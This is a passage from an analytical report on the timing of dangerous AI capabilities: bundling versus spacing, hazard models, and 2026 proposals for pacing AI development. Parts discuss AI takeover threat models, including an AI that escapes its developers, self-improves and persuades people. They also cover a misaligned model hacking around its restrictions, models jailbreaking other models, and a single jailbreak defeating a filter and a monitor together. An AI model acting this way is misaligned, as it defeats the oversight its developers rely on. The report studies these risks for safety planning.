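De Ruiter and colleagues criticise the usual practice of assessing such risks as if a country had fully recovered from each disaster before the next one. They also report that emergency responders often lack the training and equipment to handle two disasters at once, particularly when a natural disaster sets off an industrial one. Whether disasters count as consecutive depends on who is affected. About 20 cyclones hit the Philippines each year, so the national government faces one after another, but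 a particular village may face only one in a season.

Suppose that in the hazard-month example, the first hazard causes an incident, recovery takes three months of the team's time, and there is no shared work. If all three hazards arrive at once, the team finishes everything three months late, which adds nine hazard-months. The incident also adds nine if the hazards arrive six months apart, because the team falls behind on the first and never catches up. If they arrive nine months apart, it adds only three. A gap equal to the response time is enough only if nothing goes wrong, so the gaps should be somewhat longer.

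Protection against one hazard can also increase the damage from another. In Kobe, Japan, heavy tiled roofs helped houses withstand typhoons but made them more likely to collapse in the 1995 earthquake. People who prepare for one hazard at a time can easily miss such conflicts. This is a point in favour of bundling, because a builder who expects both typhoons and earthquakes will look for a roof that is safe in both.

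AI safeguards could conflict in a similar way. The fastest way to protect software from human hackers may be to let AI agents find flaws and rewrite the code with little supervision. But if those agents had harmful aims, they would have access to software that everyone depends on. Linux's developers face a simpler conflict. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) reports that they now handle AI-found bugs in public, because so many people find the same bugs that secrecy only delays the fix. Working in public brings in more helpers, but it also reveals unfixed flaws to attackers.

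### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could produce this kind of overload across all of society. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the amount of research AI systems could do would grow at least 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability gets about 10 times cheaper each year and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold.

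While AI does only a little research, this growth has little effect on the total amount of research. Once AI does as much as all human researchers together, the total rises very quickly. If humans and AI each contribute 1 unit and AI's contribution grows 25-fold over the next year, the total goes from 2 units to about 26, a 13-fold increase. Technology would speed up by less than that, since many fields depend on slow or expensive experiments. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think the increase would be enough to fit a century of progress at the old rate into less than ten years.

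To show what this might be like, they imagine everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 taking place in the decade after 1925:

- Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later.
- The Second World War lasts about seven months.
- The Cuban Missile Crisis, in late 1928, lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.
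- On average, more than one nuclear close call happens each year.

Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the participants would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people and institutions would not speed up as much as technology. If they did, history would happen faster, with the same results. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to a century of normal technical change in which everyone is awake for only 100 minutes a day. The biological weapons treaty, for example, took about four years from Britain's proposal in 1968. If technology had moved ten times as fast while diplomats kept their usual pace, they would have finished it in a world with the technology of 2008.

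In the hazard-month example, a tenfold speed-up would turn gaps of six months into gaps of about 18 days. If the single team still needed six months per hazard, the total would be

6 + 11.4 + 16.8 = 34.2 hazard-months,

almost as bad as the 36 for hazards that arrive on the same day. If the team also worked ten times as fast, the total would be only 1.8. So the argument depends on how far responders speed up too. Glasswing is a small example of the mismatch, since several partners found bugs ten times faster but volunteers could not fix them ten times faster.

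MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term *grand challenges* for developments that would force important, hard-to-reverse decisions. Their list includes AI systems taking power, a small group using AI to take power, new weapons such as engineered diseases and drone swarms, the rights of digital beings, and claims to resources in space. Separate technical teams could work on defences against drones and diseases, but governments would have to settle most of the other questions, and each country has only one legislature to handle them.

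The speed-up would probably be uneven, so some of the hazards might arrive at different times. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to be greatest in fields that rely on reasoning and simulation, such as computer science, and smaller where experiments are slow. New hacking methods might therefore appear well before new biological weapons that must be tested in a laboratory.

They don't conclude that faster progress would be worse overall, and they expect AI advisers to help with many decisions. But some challenges will come before those advisers are good enough. Some solutions also have to come early, such as agreements to share power, which people are more likely to accept before anyone knows who will be ahead. They mainly advise starting now on the work that can't wait, the same remedy as in the example of the team that started a year ahead.

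### The last missing ability

In a story in Soares and Yudkowsky's book, an AI system takes over the world by combining several abilities. It escapes from its developer's computers, improves itself through AI research, designs viruses and persuades people to help it. Critics objected that AI has progressed gradually, so such a system would be unlikely to appear without much warning.

One reply is that gradual progress can still lead to a sudden change in danger if a harmful plan needs every one of several abilities. Suppose a takeover has five steps, each depending on a different ability, and a system can do four of them with 95% reliability but the fifth with only 1%. Its chance of completing the plan is

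0.95⁴ × 0.01 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

If the fifth ability also reaches 95%, the chance rises to 0.95⁵ = 77%. This can happen even if the fifth ability is no more dangerous than the others, because it was the only one missing.

On this view, a long gap before the last ability gives people time to study the first four, but those abilities also keep improving in the meantime. If automated AI research came last, the system that gained it might already be extremely persuasive, and it could use its new ability to fix its remaining weaknesses. No one can be sure which ability will come last, because some may not be on any developer's list. For instance, models have become fairly good at jailbreaking other models without any explicit training in it.

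However, if a plan really needs all five abilities, defenders only have to block one. In the example, a safeguard that cut the reliability of any single step from 95% to 5% would reduce the chance of success from 77% to 4%. Spacing the abilities apart would give people time to find the easiest step to block and test the safeguard before AI systems had all five. Blocking one ability works less well if another can substitute for it. A system that could not design a virus might persuade or pay a biologist to do it.

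Hacking is the most worrying ability to combine with others. OpenAI treats it as a danger because people might misuse it and because a misaligned model, one whose aims conflict with its developers' aims, could use it to get around its restrictions. The attack on Hugging Face was an example of the second problem. Hacking can also defeat the safeguards against other dangers. If an intruder used AI to steal the weights of a model that can help make biological weapons, the public version's filters would not protect the stolen copy from misuse, and the biological risk would rise even though the model's knowledge of biology had not changed.

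Testers also have to look for dangerous combinations of capabilities. If four capabilities arrive together, testers have eleven combinations of two or more to examine at once. If the capabilities arrive one by one, testers have one combination to examine after the second arrival, three more after the third and seven more after the fourth.

### Does spacing only postpone the problem?

A natural objection is that all the capabilities will eventually exist together, however long the gaps between them. If AI is dangerous because of how capabilities combine, spacing their arrivals would only change when the danger begins.

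This overlooks that capabilities can exist together without all being unguarded at once. In the example with one team and no shared work, three simultaneous hazards leave at least two unguarded for the first 12 months. Four months of shared work shortens that to eight months. If the hazards arrive six months apart, no more than one is ever unguarded, with or without shared work, because safeguards against the earlier ones are in place by the time the next arrives.

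The objection is right about dangers that safeguards never fully remove. A filter that stops 99% of attempts lets through 1% for as long as people keep trying, whether capabilities arrive together or spaced apart. Safeguards may also fail as a capability improves, so protection that worked against an early form of persuasion could do very little against the form that exists when the last capability arrives. Spacing makes the transition less dangerous, but it can't make the final combination safe unless the safeguards keep working.

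Delaying a model's release gives lasting protection against the flaws that maintainers fix in the meantime, provided that people install the fixes. Anthropic could only postpone the danger from other flaws by holding back Mythos Preview, because attackers were always going to get models as good. If open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in hacking, a downloadable match for Mythos Preview was due in October or November 2026. By then, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and the rest were still there for attackers to find.

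## How the risks add up over a sequence

The chance of getting through several dangers depends partly on whether the disasters tend to happen together, how long people stay exposed, and which danger comes first.

### Risks that strike together

Suppose two capabilities each bring a 10% risk of unrecoverable harm. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both disasters is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If either both disasters happen or neither does, the chance is 90%. The expected number of disasters is 0.2 in both cases. But humanity can only go extinct once, so it is better for both disasters to happen in the same future than in different ones.

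For harm that people can recover from, coinciding disasters are usually worse. Suppose one disaster does 1 unit of harm but two at once do 3, because hospitals and emergency services can't cope with both. Independent risks then bring an expected harm of 0.18 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 0.21, while risks that always strike together bring 0.1 × 3 = 0.30. More generally, if each disaster has probability *p*, both happen with probability *q*, and both together do *D* units of harm, the expected harm is

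2*p* + *q*(*D* − 2).

A stronger link between the risks raises *q*, which increases the expected harm if two disasters are more than twice as bad as one and reduces it if they are less than twice as bad. Extinction is the extreme case of the latter, with *D* equal to 1.

Risks can also be linked because they depend on the same unknown fact, such as how hard it is to make AI safe. Suppose there is an even chance that safeguards work perfectly, in which case no capability brings any risk, or that they work badly, in which case each brings a 20% risk. The average is still 10%, but the chance of avoiding two disasters is

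0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.82, or 82%.

That is hardly different from the 81% for independent risks. Over ten capabilities, though, the chance of avoiding every disaster is 55%, compared with 35% if the risks were independent. Treating a long list of risks as independent may therefore be too pessimistic.

In the same example, people who get through the first danger should lower their estimate of the second from 10% to 8.9%, because their survival is some evidence that safeguards work. The lower estimate is not a benefit of spacing, since the chance of avoiding both disasters is 82% whether the two capabilities arrive on the same day or spaced apart.

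### One fault in a shared safeguard

A *common-mode failure* is one fault that defeats the protection against several hazards at once. For example, a weakness in the controls on a model's weights could let a thief take both its biological and its hacking abilities. A shared safeguard can still be safer than separate ones. If two hazards have separate safeguards, each with an independent 10% chance of failing disastrously, people avoid both disasters 81% of the time. With one shared safeguard that has the same 10% chance of failing, they avoid both 90% of the time. When the harm is unrecoverable, the shared safeguard is better as long as its chance of failing is below 19%.

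The case is different when several safeguards protect against the same hazard, because then only one of them has to work. Two independent layers that each fail 10% of the time both fail only 1% of the time. If they always fail together, the figure is 10%, and the extra layer is useless. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this point to methods of making AI systems safe. It compares seven methods and seven ways in which they can fail, to see how far the failures overlap. Even a small overlap does a lot of damage. If one failure in ten has a cause that affects both layers, they both fail about

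0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09² = 0.018, or 1.8%

of the time, nearly twice as often as independent layers.

Developers can therefore share a safeguard across hazards fairly safely if the layers behind it are of a different kind. A filter on users' requests and a monitor of the model's actions could protect against both biological misuse and hacking. But if they relied on the same underlying model, one jailbreak might get past both.

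Spacing out dangerous capabilities gives people a chance to find a fault in a shared safeguard while only one capability depends on it. Suppose two capabilities share a safeguard that has a 10% chance of containing a serious fault, and the fault would lead to one disaster for each capability. If both arrive together, the expected number of disasters is 0.2. If they arrive apart, and people have a 50% chance of finding and repairing the fault after the first disaster and before the second capability arrives, the expected number falls to 0.15. But if the first disaster is unrecoverable, the chance of catastrophe is 10% on either schedule.

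### Risks that grow with time

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of risk in *Superintelligence* (2014). A *state risk* comes from being in a vulnerable condition, so it grows with the time people spend there. A *step risk* comes from a transition, such as switching on a new kind of system, and people face it once. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, because the longer people wait, the more likely one is to hit. The total risk of a step does not generally depend on how long the transition lasts.

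Many AI capabilities bring both state risks and step risks. A public model that can help hackers is mainly a state risk, because attackers get another opportunity every month. Training a model that can automate AI research is closer to a step risk, because the greatest danger may come when developers first run a system whose behaviour nobody yet understands.

Moving two step risks further apart does nothing to either of them, unless people use the time to prepare. It does give any state risk longer to act. If a gap adds 24 months of exposure to a 0.5% monthly risk of catastrophe, the added risk is

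1 − 0.995²⁴ = 0.11, or 11%.

In the earlier example, learning from a 10% risk halved a later 20% risk, which raised the chance of avoiding both disasters from 72% to 81%. If the learning took these 24 months, the chance would fall back to 0.81 × 0.887 ≈ 72%.

A monthly risk of 0.5% is very high compared with estimates for dangers such as nuclear war and asteroids. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent, at about 1 in 1,000 per century from nuclear war and the same from climate change. Adding asteroids, natural pandemics and other sources, McAleese gets a total state risk of about 0.003% a year. The rate in the example above, about 6% a year, is nearly 2,000 times higher.

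McAleese also guesses that each extra year of safety research would cut the risk from *superintelligence*, AI far better than the best humans in almost every field, by about one percentage point. That is roughly 300 times the yearly state risk, so waiting seems to remove far more risk than it adds. The guess assumes a starting risk of 50% and steady progress over 50 years, and McAleese calls both figures very uncertain. But the ratio is so large that they could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion.

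The bigger doubt is whether the background risk would stay so low. *Superintelligence 27*, notes from a reading group on Bostrom's book, records an objection based on the Great Filter, the idea that something stops nearly all life from spreading through space. If that obstacle still lies ahead, waiting could be more dangerous than lists of known risks suggest. More concretely, Bostrom (2026) suggests in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that AI just short of human level might make the world more dangerous by spreading new biological weapons or drone swarms, or by raising the stakes between rival countries. So a gap after the first dangerous AI capability may be much more dangerous than a gap before it. The danger depends mostly on how well the safeguards against that first capability work.

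### How long to wait

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient who waits may get a better surgeon but could die of the disease while waiting. In a simple model that Bostrom attributes to Binder (2021), people should keep waiting as long as the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch is higher than the yearly background risk.

Suppose the next step carries a 20% risk, and a month of research lowers it to 19%. The chance of success rises from 80% to 81%, a proportional gain of 1.25%. If the background risk during that month is 0.5%, waiting is worthwhile. Later, when the risk is down to 10%, research may have slowed so much that a month removes only 0.4 percentage points. The gain is then 0.4/90 = 0.44%, which is less than the background risk, so waiting is no longer worthwhile.

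Oddly, very fast and very slow safety research both favour an early launch in Bostrom's calculations. A long wait gains little in either case, because fast research soon removes most of the risk and slow research barely reduces it. The longest delays are worthwhile when progress is fairly slow but still useful.

Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it in their work. After perhaps a year or so of fast progress, they would run out of easy improvements. This favours quick development followed by a short pause before full deployment, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A gap between building a capability in the laboratory and releasing it could therefore be more useful than an equally long gap before anyone has built it, but only if the laboratory can contain the danger.

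Bostrom recommends short delays partly because his paper considers only people already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day, many from diseases that superintelligence might cure. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations would accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction.

### Which danger should come first

Some capabilities can make later ones safer. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gives the example of superintelligence and advanced *nanotechnology*, machines that build things atom by atom and might be able to copy themselves out of control. Bostrom preferred superintelligence to come first because it could advise governments and speed up work on defences, which would shorten the period in which people had dangerous nanotechnology but no protection against it. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, and people would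 have to face the dangers of superintelligence either way.

Suppose capability A carries a 10% risk of disaster and capability B a 20% risk, and having A first halves B's risk. If A comes first, the chance of avoiding both disasters is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If B comes first, it is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. The table shows some other possibilities.

| Effect of the earlier capability | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
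| It doesn't affect the later one | 72% | 72% |
| A halves B's risk, but B doesn't affect A's | 81% | 72% |
| Each halves the other's risk | 81% | 76% |
| A raises B's risk by half, but B doesn't affect A's | 63% | 72% |

If each capability would reduce the other's risk by the same proportion, the less risky one should come first, because halving a large risk removes more risk than halving a small one.

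Even if A arrives first, people need time to use it against B, so the chance is still about 72% if B arrives a week later. A longer gap gives them that time, so if A is useful against B, spacing helps even when there has been no incident to learn from.

How the order comes about also matters. McAleese points out that rushing superintelligence so it arrives before other dangerous technologies leaves less time to make it safe. In the example, if rushing A doubled its risk to 20%, the chance of avoiding both disasters would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and there would be no gain from the better order. Slowing B avoids this problem, if anyone can do it.

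An early AI capability might also weaken people's ability to handle a later one, as in the last row of the table. FAI's *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023), a commentary from an American think tank, argues that AI could overwhelm existing institutions before it surpasses human ability. Governments would then face the later risks with institutions that were already damaged.

The order of developments within AI research may matter most. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, uses the term *safety tax* for the amount people must invest to stay safe. The tax falls if AI automates safety research before capabilities research, and rises if the order is reversed. AI that helped companies and governments coordinate could make it easier to invest enough when the tax is high, provided it came before the most dangerous period.

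Cotton-Barratt suspects that capabilities research will be easier to automate early, because it is easier to measure. A computer can score a model on a coding test, but it takes more judgement to tell whether a new training method is safe. If so, capabilities research will by default be automated before safety research, which is the bad order. A capability threshold for "automated AI research" could hide this, because a company would record the same crossing whichever kind of research its models had learned to do.

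People can also use the expected order to decide what to prepare for. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* would leave most work on nanotechnology until later, because it will probably arrive late, when superintelligence may be able to help. That is sensible if the forecast is right, but if nanotechnology came early, people would be unprepared and would not have superintelligence to help them.

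### The pacing papers' hazard model

The economist Li Gan has combined state risk, step risk and safety research in one equation. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses it to study competition between AI companies, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses it to study limits on risk and delay. The equation is

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *Ḟ*] × e^(−*S*).

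| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| λ | The *hazard*: the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes, if it hasn't struck already |
| *F* | AI capability, from 0 when AI can automate software engineering to 1 when it outperforms top human experts at virtually everything |
| *Ḟ* | How fast capability is rising, per month |
| *h*(*F*) | State hazard: the monthly danger of having a model of capability *F*, before any safety research |
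| *k*(*F*) | Step hazard: the danger of each unit of capability gained, before any safety research |
| *S* | The stock of safety knowledge that researchers have built up |

Gan calculates the probability of catastrophe over a period from the total of the monthly hazards. If the total is *H*, the probability is 1 − e^(−*H*). For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a total of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. The 24 months at 0.5% in the earlier example have the same total, so they carry the same risk.

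Suppose a company halves its speed but learns nothing about safety in the extra time. It spends twice as long at each level of capability, so the total state hazard doubles. The step hazard per month halves but lasts for twice as many months, so its total stays the same. In this model, slowing down without learning increases the overall risk.

Learning can reverse that result. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves every later hazard, since e^(−0.69) is about 0.5. In Gan's example, a month of safety research at a company's usual rate adds 0.086 to *S*, so a year adds about 1.03. That multiplies every later hazard by

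e^(−1.03) = 0.36.

In other words, a year of research removes almost two-thirds of the danger at each later level of capability.

The 0.36 is an assumption. Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from the bottom of the scale to the top in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The group thinks strict safety rules could cut that chance to about 40%. Gan treats those rules as a 12-month pause and chooses the research productivity that gives the 40%, so the 0.36 is derived from the group's judgement. Gan says the numbers are illustrative, and cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are only 5 to 10%.

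The model is more useful for showing when a pause would help. A month's pause early on adds little risk, because the existing AI system is not very dangerous, and what researchers learn makes all later development safer. Near the end, the existing system is already dangerous and little development remains to benefit from the research. If development resumed at its former pace after the pause, an extra month of ordinary safety research would reduce the total hazard until about month 16 of the 18, and increase it after that.

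This seems to contradict Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause late, mainly because the two make different assumptions about research. In Gan's main example, research is equally productive throughout and its lessons never go out of date, so the best time for a year-long pause is the very start. When Gan instead assumes that productivity triples along the way and that half of any early knowledge is out of date by the end, the best starting date moves to about month 9, though waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%. Either change alone has little effect.

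The model covers only one kind of catastrophe, in which people lose control of AI, and it has one scale of capability and one stock of knowledge. It is therefore better evidence about how fast AI should develop than about how far apart hacking, biology and other capabilities should arrive. To cover spacing, it would need a separate hazard for each capability, with research on one protecting only partly against the others. If 40% of the knowledge from a year of work on hacking also applied to biology, it would multiply the biological hazard by e^(−0.41) = 0.66, compared with 0.36 if all of it applied.

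### Weighing bundling against spacing

A rough formula can bring together set-up costs, overload, learning and exposure. For two capabilities with the same basic risk, bundled arrival is better when

2*p*(1 + *o*)(1 − *s*) < *p*(2 − *wt*) + *x*.

The left side is the risk if the capabilities arrive together. Each brings a risk *p*, which overload increases by a fraction *o* and joint set-up reduces by a fraction *s*. The right side is the risk if they arrive apart. People face the full risk *p* from the earlier capability, then have a chance *w* of getting a usable lesson from it. That lesson removes a fraction *t* (for transfer) of the later capability's risk. The extra risk from longer exposure is *x*.

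As an illustration, take *p* = 0.1, *o* = 0.2, *w* = 0.5, *t* = 0.4 and *x* = 0.01. Spaced arrival then has a total of

0.1 × (2 − 0.2) + 0.01 = 0.19.

If joint set-up removes 15% of the risk, the total for bundled arrival is 0.2 × 1.2 × 0.85 = 0.204, so spacing is better. If it removes 30%, the total is 0.168, and bundling is better. The two are equal when joint set-up removes about 21%. Nobody has measured any of these numbers for AI, so the example illustrates how the considerations interact but can't settle which side is right.

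The next table starts from the case in which spacing wins and changes one number at a time.

| Change | Together | Apart | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*s* = 0.15) | 0.204 | 0.190 | Spacing |
| No overload (*o* = 0) | 0.170 | 0.190 | Bundling |
| No usable lesson (*w* = 0) | 0.204 | 0.210 | Bundling |
| Lessons transfer twice as well (*t* = 0.8) | 0.204 | 0.170 | Spacing |
| Longer exposure (*x* = 0.05) | 0.204 | 0.230 | Bundling |

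Spacing's advantage in the first row is small enough that, at a background risk of 0.5% a month, more than about five months of added exposure would remove it. But *x* may be zero. In the even and paired schedules at the start of the report, the capabilities arrived over the same three years and went unprotected for the same total time, so spacing them evenly added no exposure.

Exposure also matters more when *p* is small. With *p* at 0.01 and everything else as in the first row, the total is 0.020 for bundling and 0.028 for spacing. An extra month of exposure that would be worth accepting to reduce a 10% risk may be far too much when the risk is only 1%.

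The value of *s* is easy to overestimate. Developers who meet the dangers one at a time can still reuse earlier work, as Anthropic did when it based its hacking classifiers on existing ones. The formula omits this benefit of spaced arrival, so *s* should include only the protection that developers gain by building safeguards together and would not get by reusing earlier ones.

The formula also adds the probabilities, which is a simplification. The sums give the expected number of disasters but slightly overstate the chance of at least one. If the risks are independent, that chance in the first row is 19.4% for bundling and 18.0% for spacing. With *s* at 0.3, it is 16.1% for bundling. In both cases, the better option is the same as with the sums. When harm is recoverable, the sums understate how bad bundling is, because they count two simultaneous disasters as only twice as bad as one.

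Correlation between the risks can change the answer when the harm is unrecoverable. Suppose anyone who escapes the larger risk also escapes the smaller one. In the first row, the chance of catastrophe would then be 10.2% with bundling and 10.9% with spacing, so bundling would be slightly better. The lesson from the earlier danger would not help, because everyone who lived to use it would have survived the later danger anyway.

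## Whether anyone can choose the timing

Companies and governments have three ways to change when dangerous capabilities arrive. They can slow all AI progress, change what models learn about a particular subject, or control who may use a finished model. Each method affects the timing of different stages in a capability's arrival.

| Lever | In the laboratory | In public use | In downloadable weights |
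|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of all progress | Later | Later | Later, if open-weight developers slow down too |
| Training of one capability | Later for that capability | Later for that capability | Later, if open-weight developers do the same |
| Access to finished models | No change | Later | Little change, unless rivals were copying the model |

Controlling access therefore does little about automated AI research, which has its effect inside the laboratory.

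### What builds up during a pause

A pause in training could make the capabilities it delays arrive together, because it can create an *overhang*, a stock of unused resources, such as chips or known methods, that lets capabilities jump once a restraint ends. If developers stop training for a year while factories keep making chips, the first models after the pause could be much stronger than the last ones before it and might cross several thresholds at once.

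The size of the effect depends on how fast resources grow. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that four times the computing power makes research twice as fast. After a one-year pause, development would then restart at twice the speed. Suppose that capabilities A, B and C would arrive ten months apart without a pause, and that the pause begins as soon as A arrives.

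| | Gap from A to B | Gap from B to C |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 10 months | 10 months |
| One-year pause, chips keep accumulating | 17.7 months | 7.0 months |
| One-year pause, chip supply frozen too | 22 months | 10 months |

The pause lengthens the gap in which it falls and shortens the next one. If safeguards take eight months, B and C would be spaced without the pause and bundled with it. However, C still arrives almost five months later, so people who use the pause to prepare for both B and C are better off.

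Some people concerned about AI risk once concluded that developers should advance as fast as possible. They reasoned that if the best models always needed most of the world's chips, no stock of spare chips could build up, and change would at least be gradual. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this strategy suicidal. An AI system that needed a large share of the world's computing power might soon discover better algorithms and chip designs, after which the same resources could run a thousand faster systems. And if training a model takes more computing power than running it, the hardware freed when training ends could run many copies anyway. Racing would also not teach developers how to give AI the aims they intend.

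The supplement adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. The added hardware means that a pause now would leave a larger overhang than a pause in 2023 would have, though Altman's actions don't refute the argument.

AI safety researchers have also debated whether visible progress now slows progress later by using up the easy improvements early. Suppose that making AI look a year more advanced today brings dangerous AI forward by only six months, since building chips and training staff also take time. People lose a year now but regain six months near the end, which makes up for the loss if time near the end is twice as useful for safety. Even the researcher who made this case thought that faster progress had probably been harmful on balance since about GPT-3. Critics replied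 that impressive models attract attention and money, which can speed up later progress. A preliminary look at a small dataset on AI and other technologies found no sign that a large advance slowed the ones that followed.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed.

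The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes three criticisms: Chinese companies would have no reason to wait, the executives who signed could just stop, and large companies may want rules that keep smaller rivals out. Experts in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, answer the second criticism by saying that a company slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious ones.

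AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a specified capability level. The organization thinks the US government could already require this of American companies with little preparation. One reader objected that no existing law allows it.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits for their models and promise not to pass them until they can understand and monitor the models better. The limits would be based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text that is closely tied to pretraining loss. OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8, compared with roughly 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (lower is better), according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,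 added that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Developers would now reach such limits quickly. At the rates Cotra and Denain estimated, a fall of 0.02 took about 11 months before February 2026 and now takes less than seven weeks.

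In December, Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but raised three objections to using loss as a limit. The most serious is that loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, gives figures for several OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
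|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also objects that a company can shift its score by changing how it trains a model or formats the test. Mowshowitz similarly argues that scores are hard to compare between companies because their models split text into pieces in different ways. Finally, Kaplan argues that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. He would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

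Computing power is no better as a measure. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's SB 53 uses that figure as its threshold for a frontier model. Part of the problem, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, is that some kinds of training add much more capability per unit of computing power than others.

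### Why a general limit may not separate two dangers

Even with a perfect measure of general ability, developers who want to space dangerous capabilities apart would have to know in advance where to stop. On the imaginary scale used earlier, models become dangerous in biology at 100 points, in hacking at 110 and in AI research at 120. If every developer stops at 95 for a year, all three dangers arrive later, but the gaps between them do not grow, and an overhang may shrink them. If they stop at 105, the whole year falls between biology and hacking. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked, however, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity.

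Developers could instead raise the limit in regular steps and finish new safeguards before each one. Two capabilities would then be spaced only if a limit happened to fall between their thresholds. If the thresholds are *d* points apart, the steps are *s* points high, and nobody knows where on the scale the thresholds lie, the chance of that is

*d*/*s*, as long as *d* is smaller than *s*.

If two capabilities have thresholds 10 points apart and developers advance in steps of 20, the chance that the capabilities arrive separately is 50%. If the thresholds are only 2 points apart, it is 10%. Smaller steps improve the chance, but each extra step requires another round of testing and waiting. If the thresholds are at exactly the same level, no general limit can separate the two capabilities.

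*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal from GovAI, would start a pause when tests find a sufficiently dangerous capability in one company's model. That company would pause and notify the others, which would pause related work too. The proposal cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect such capabilities. The pause would begin just after a capability arrived, which in the overhang example lengthens the next gap by almost eight months. It can't separate two dangerous capabilities if they arrive in the same model, or if testers notice the first only after the second has arrived.

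### Holding back one capability

*Differential technology development* means delaying technologies that increase risk and advancing those that reduce it. Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002. In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed it into a principle for governments and funders, and distinguished three kinds of technology worth advancing:

- Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less harmful, as a monitor does for an AI agent.
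- Defensive technologies protect people from it, as automatic patching does against hackers.
- Substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk. A narrow model for designing vaccines might replace a general one that could also help design a weapon.

The principle requires people to foresee which technologies will matter and to have some influence over their timing. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible, even after a harmful technology has begun to spread.

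Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* applies this to AI. Many plans for an international AI project would give it control of all frontier training, but Forethought would limit its monopoly to large training runs aimed at automating AI research or producing other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still build other advanced systems. Governments would use grants, prizes and purchase commitments to encourage AI that helps people forecast events, analyse policy or negotiate agreements. If those tools came first, people would be better prepared for the dangerous capabilities.

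The hard part is defining the forbidden ability, because a model that gets better at ordinary programming also gets better at AI research, whatever its developer was aiming for. One reader asked Forethought how a rule could do this. Forethought answered that laws against financial fraud work without listing every kind of fraud, and that so few companies can afford the largest training runs that inspectors could watch them closely. McCandlish's figures weaken the second point, because a high computing threshold might not cover the most capable models. Forethought also acknowledges that outsiders might retrain a permitted model to restore a forbidden ability.

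This approach suits biology better, because much of the danger comes from specialised knowledge that a developer can leave out of the training text. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological threats out of the training text for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models knew much less about the subject and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

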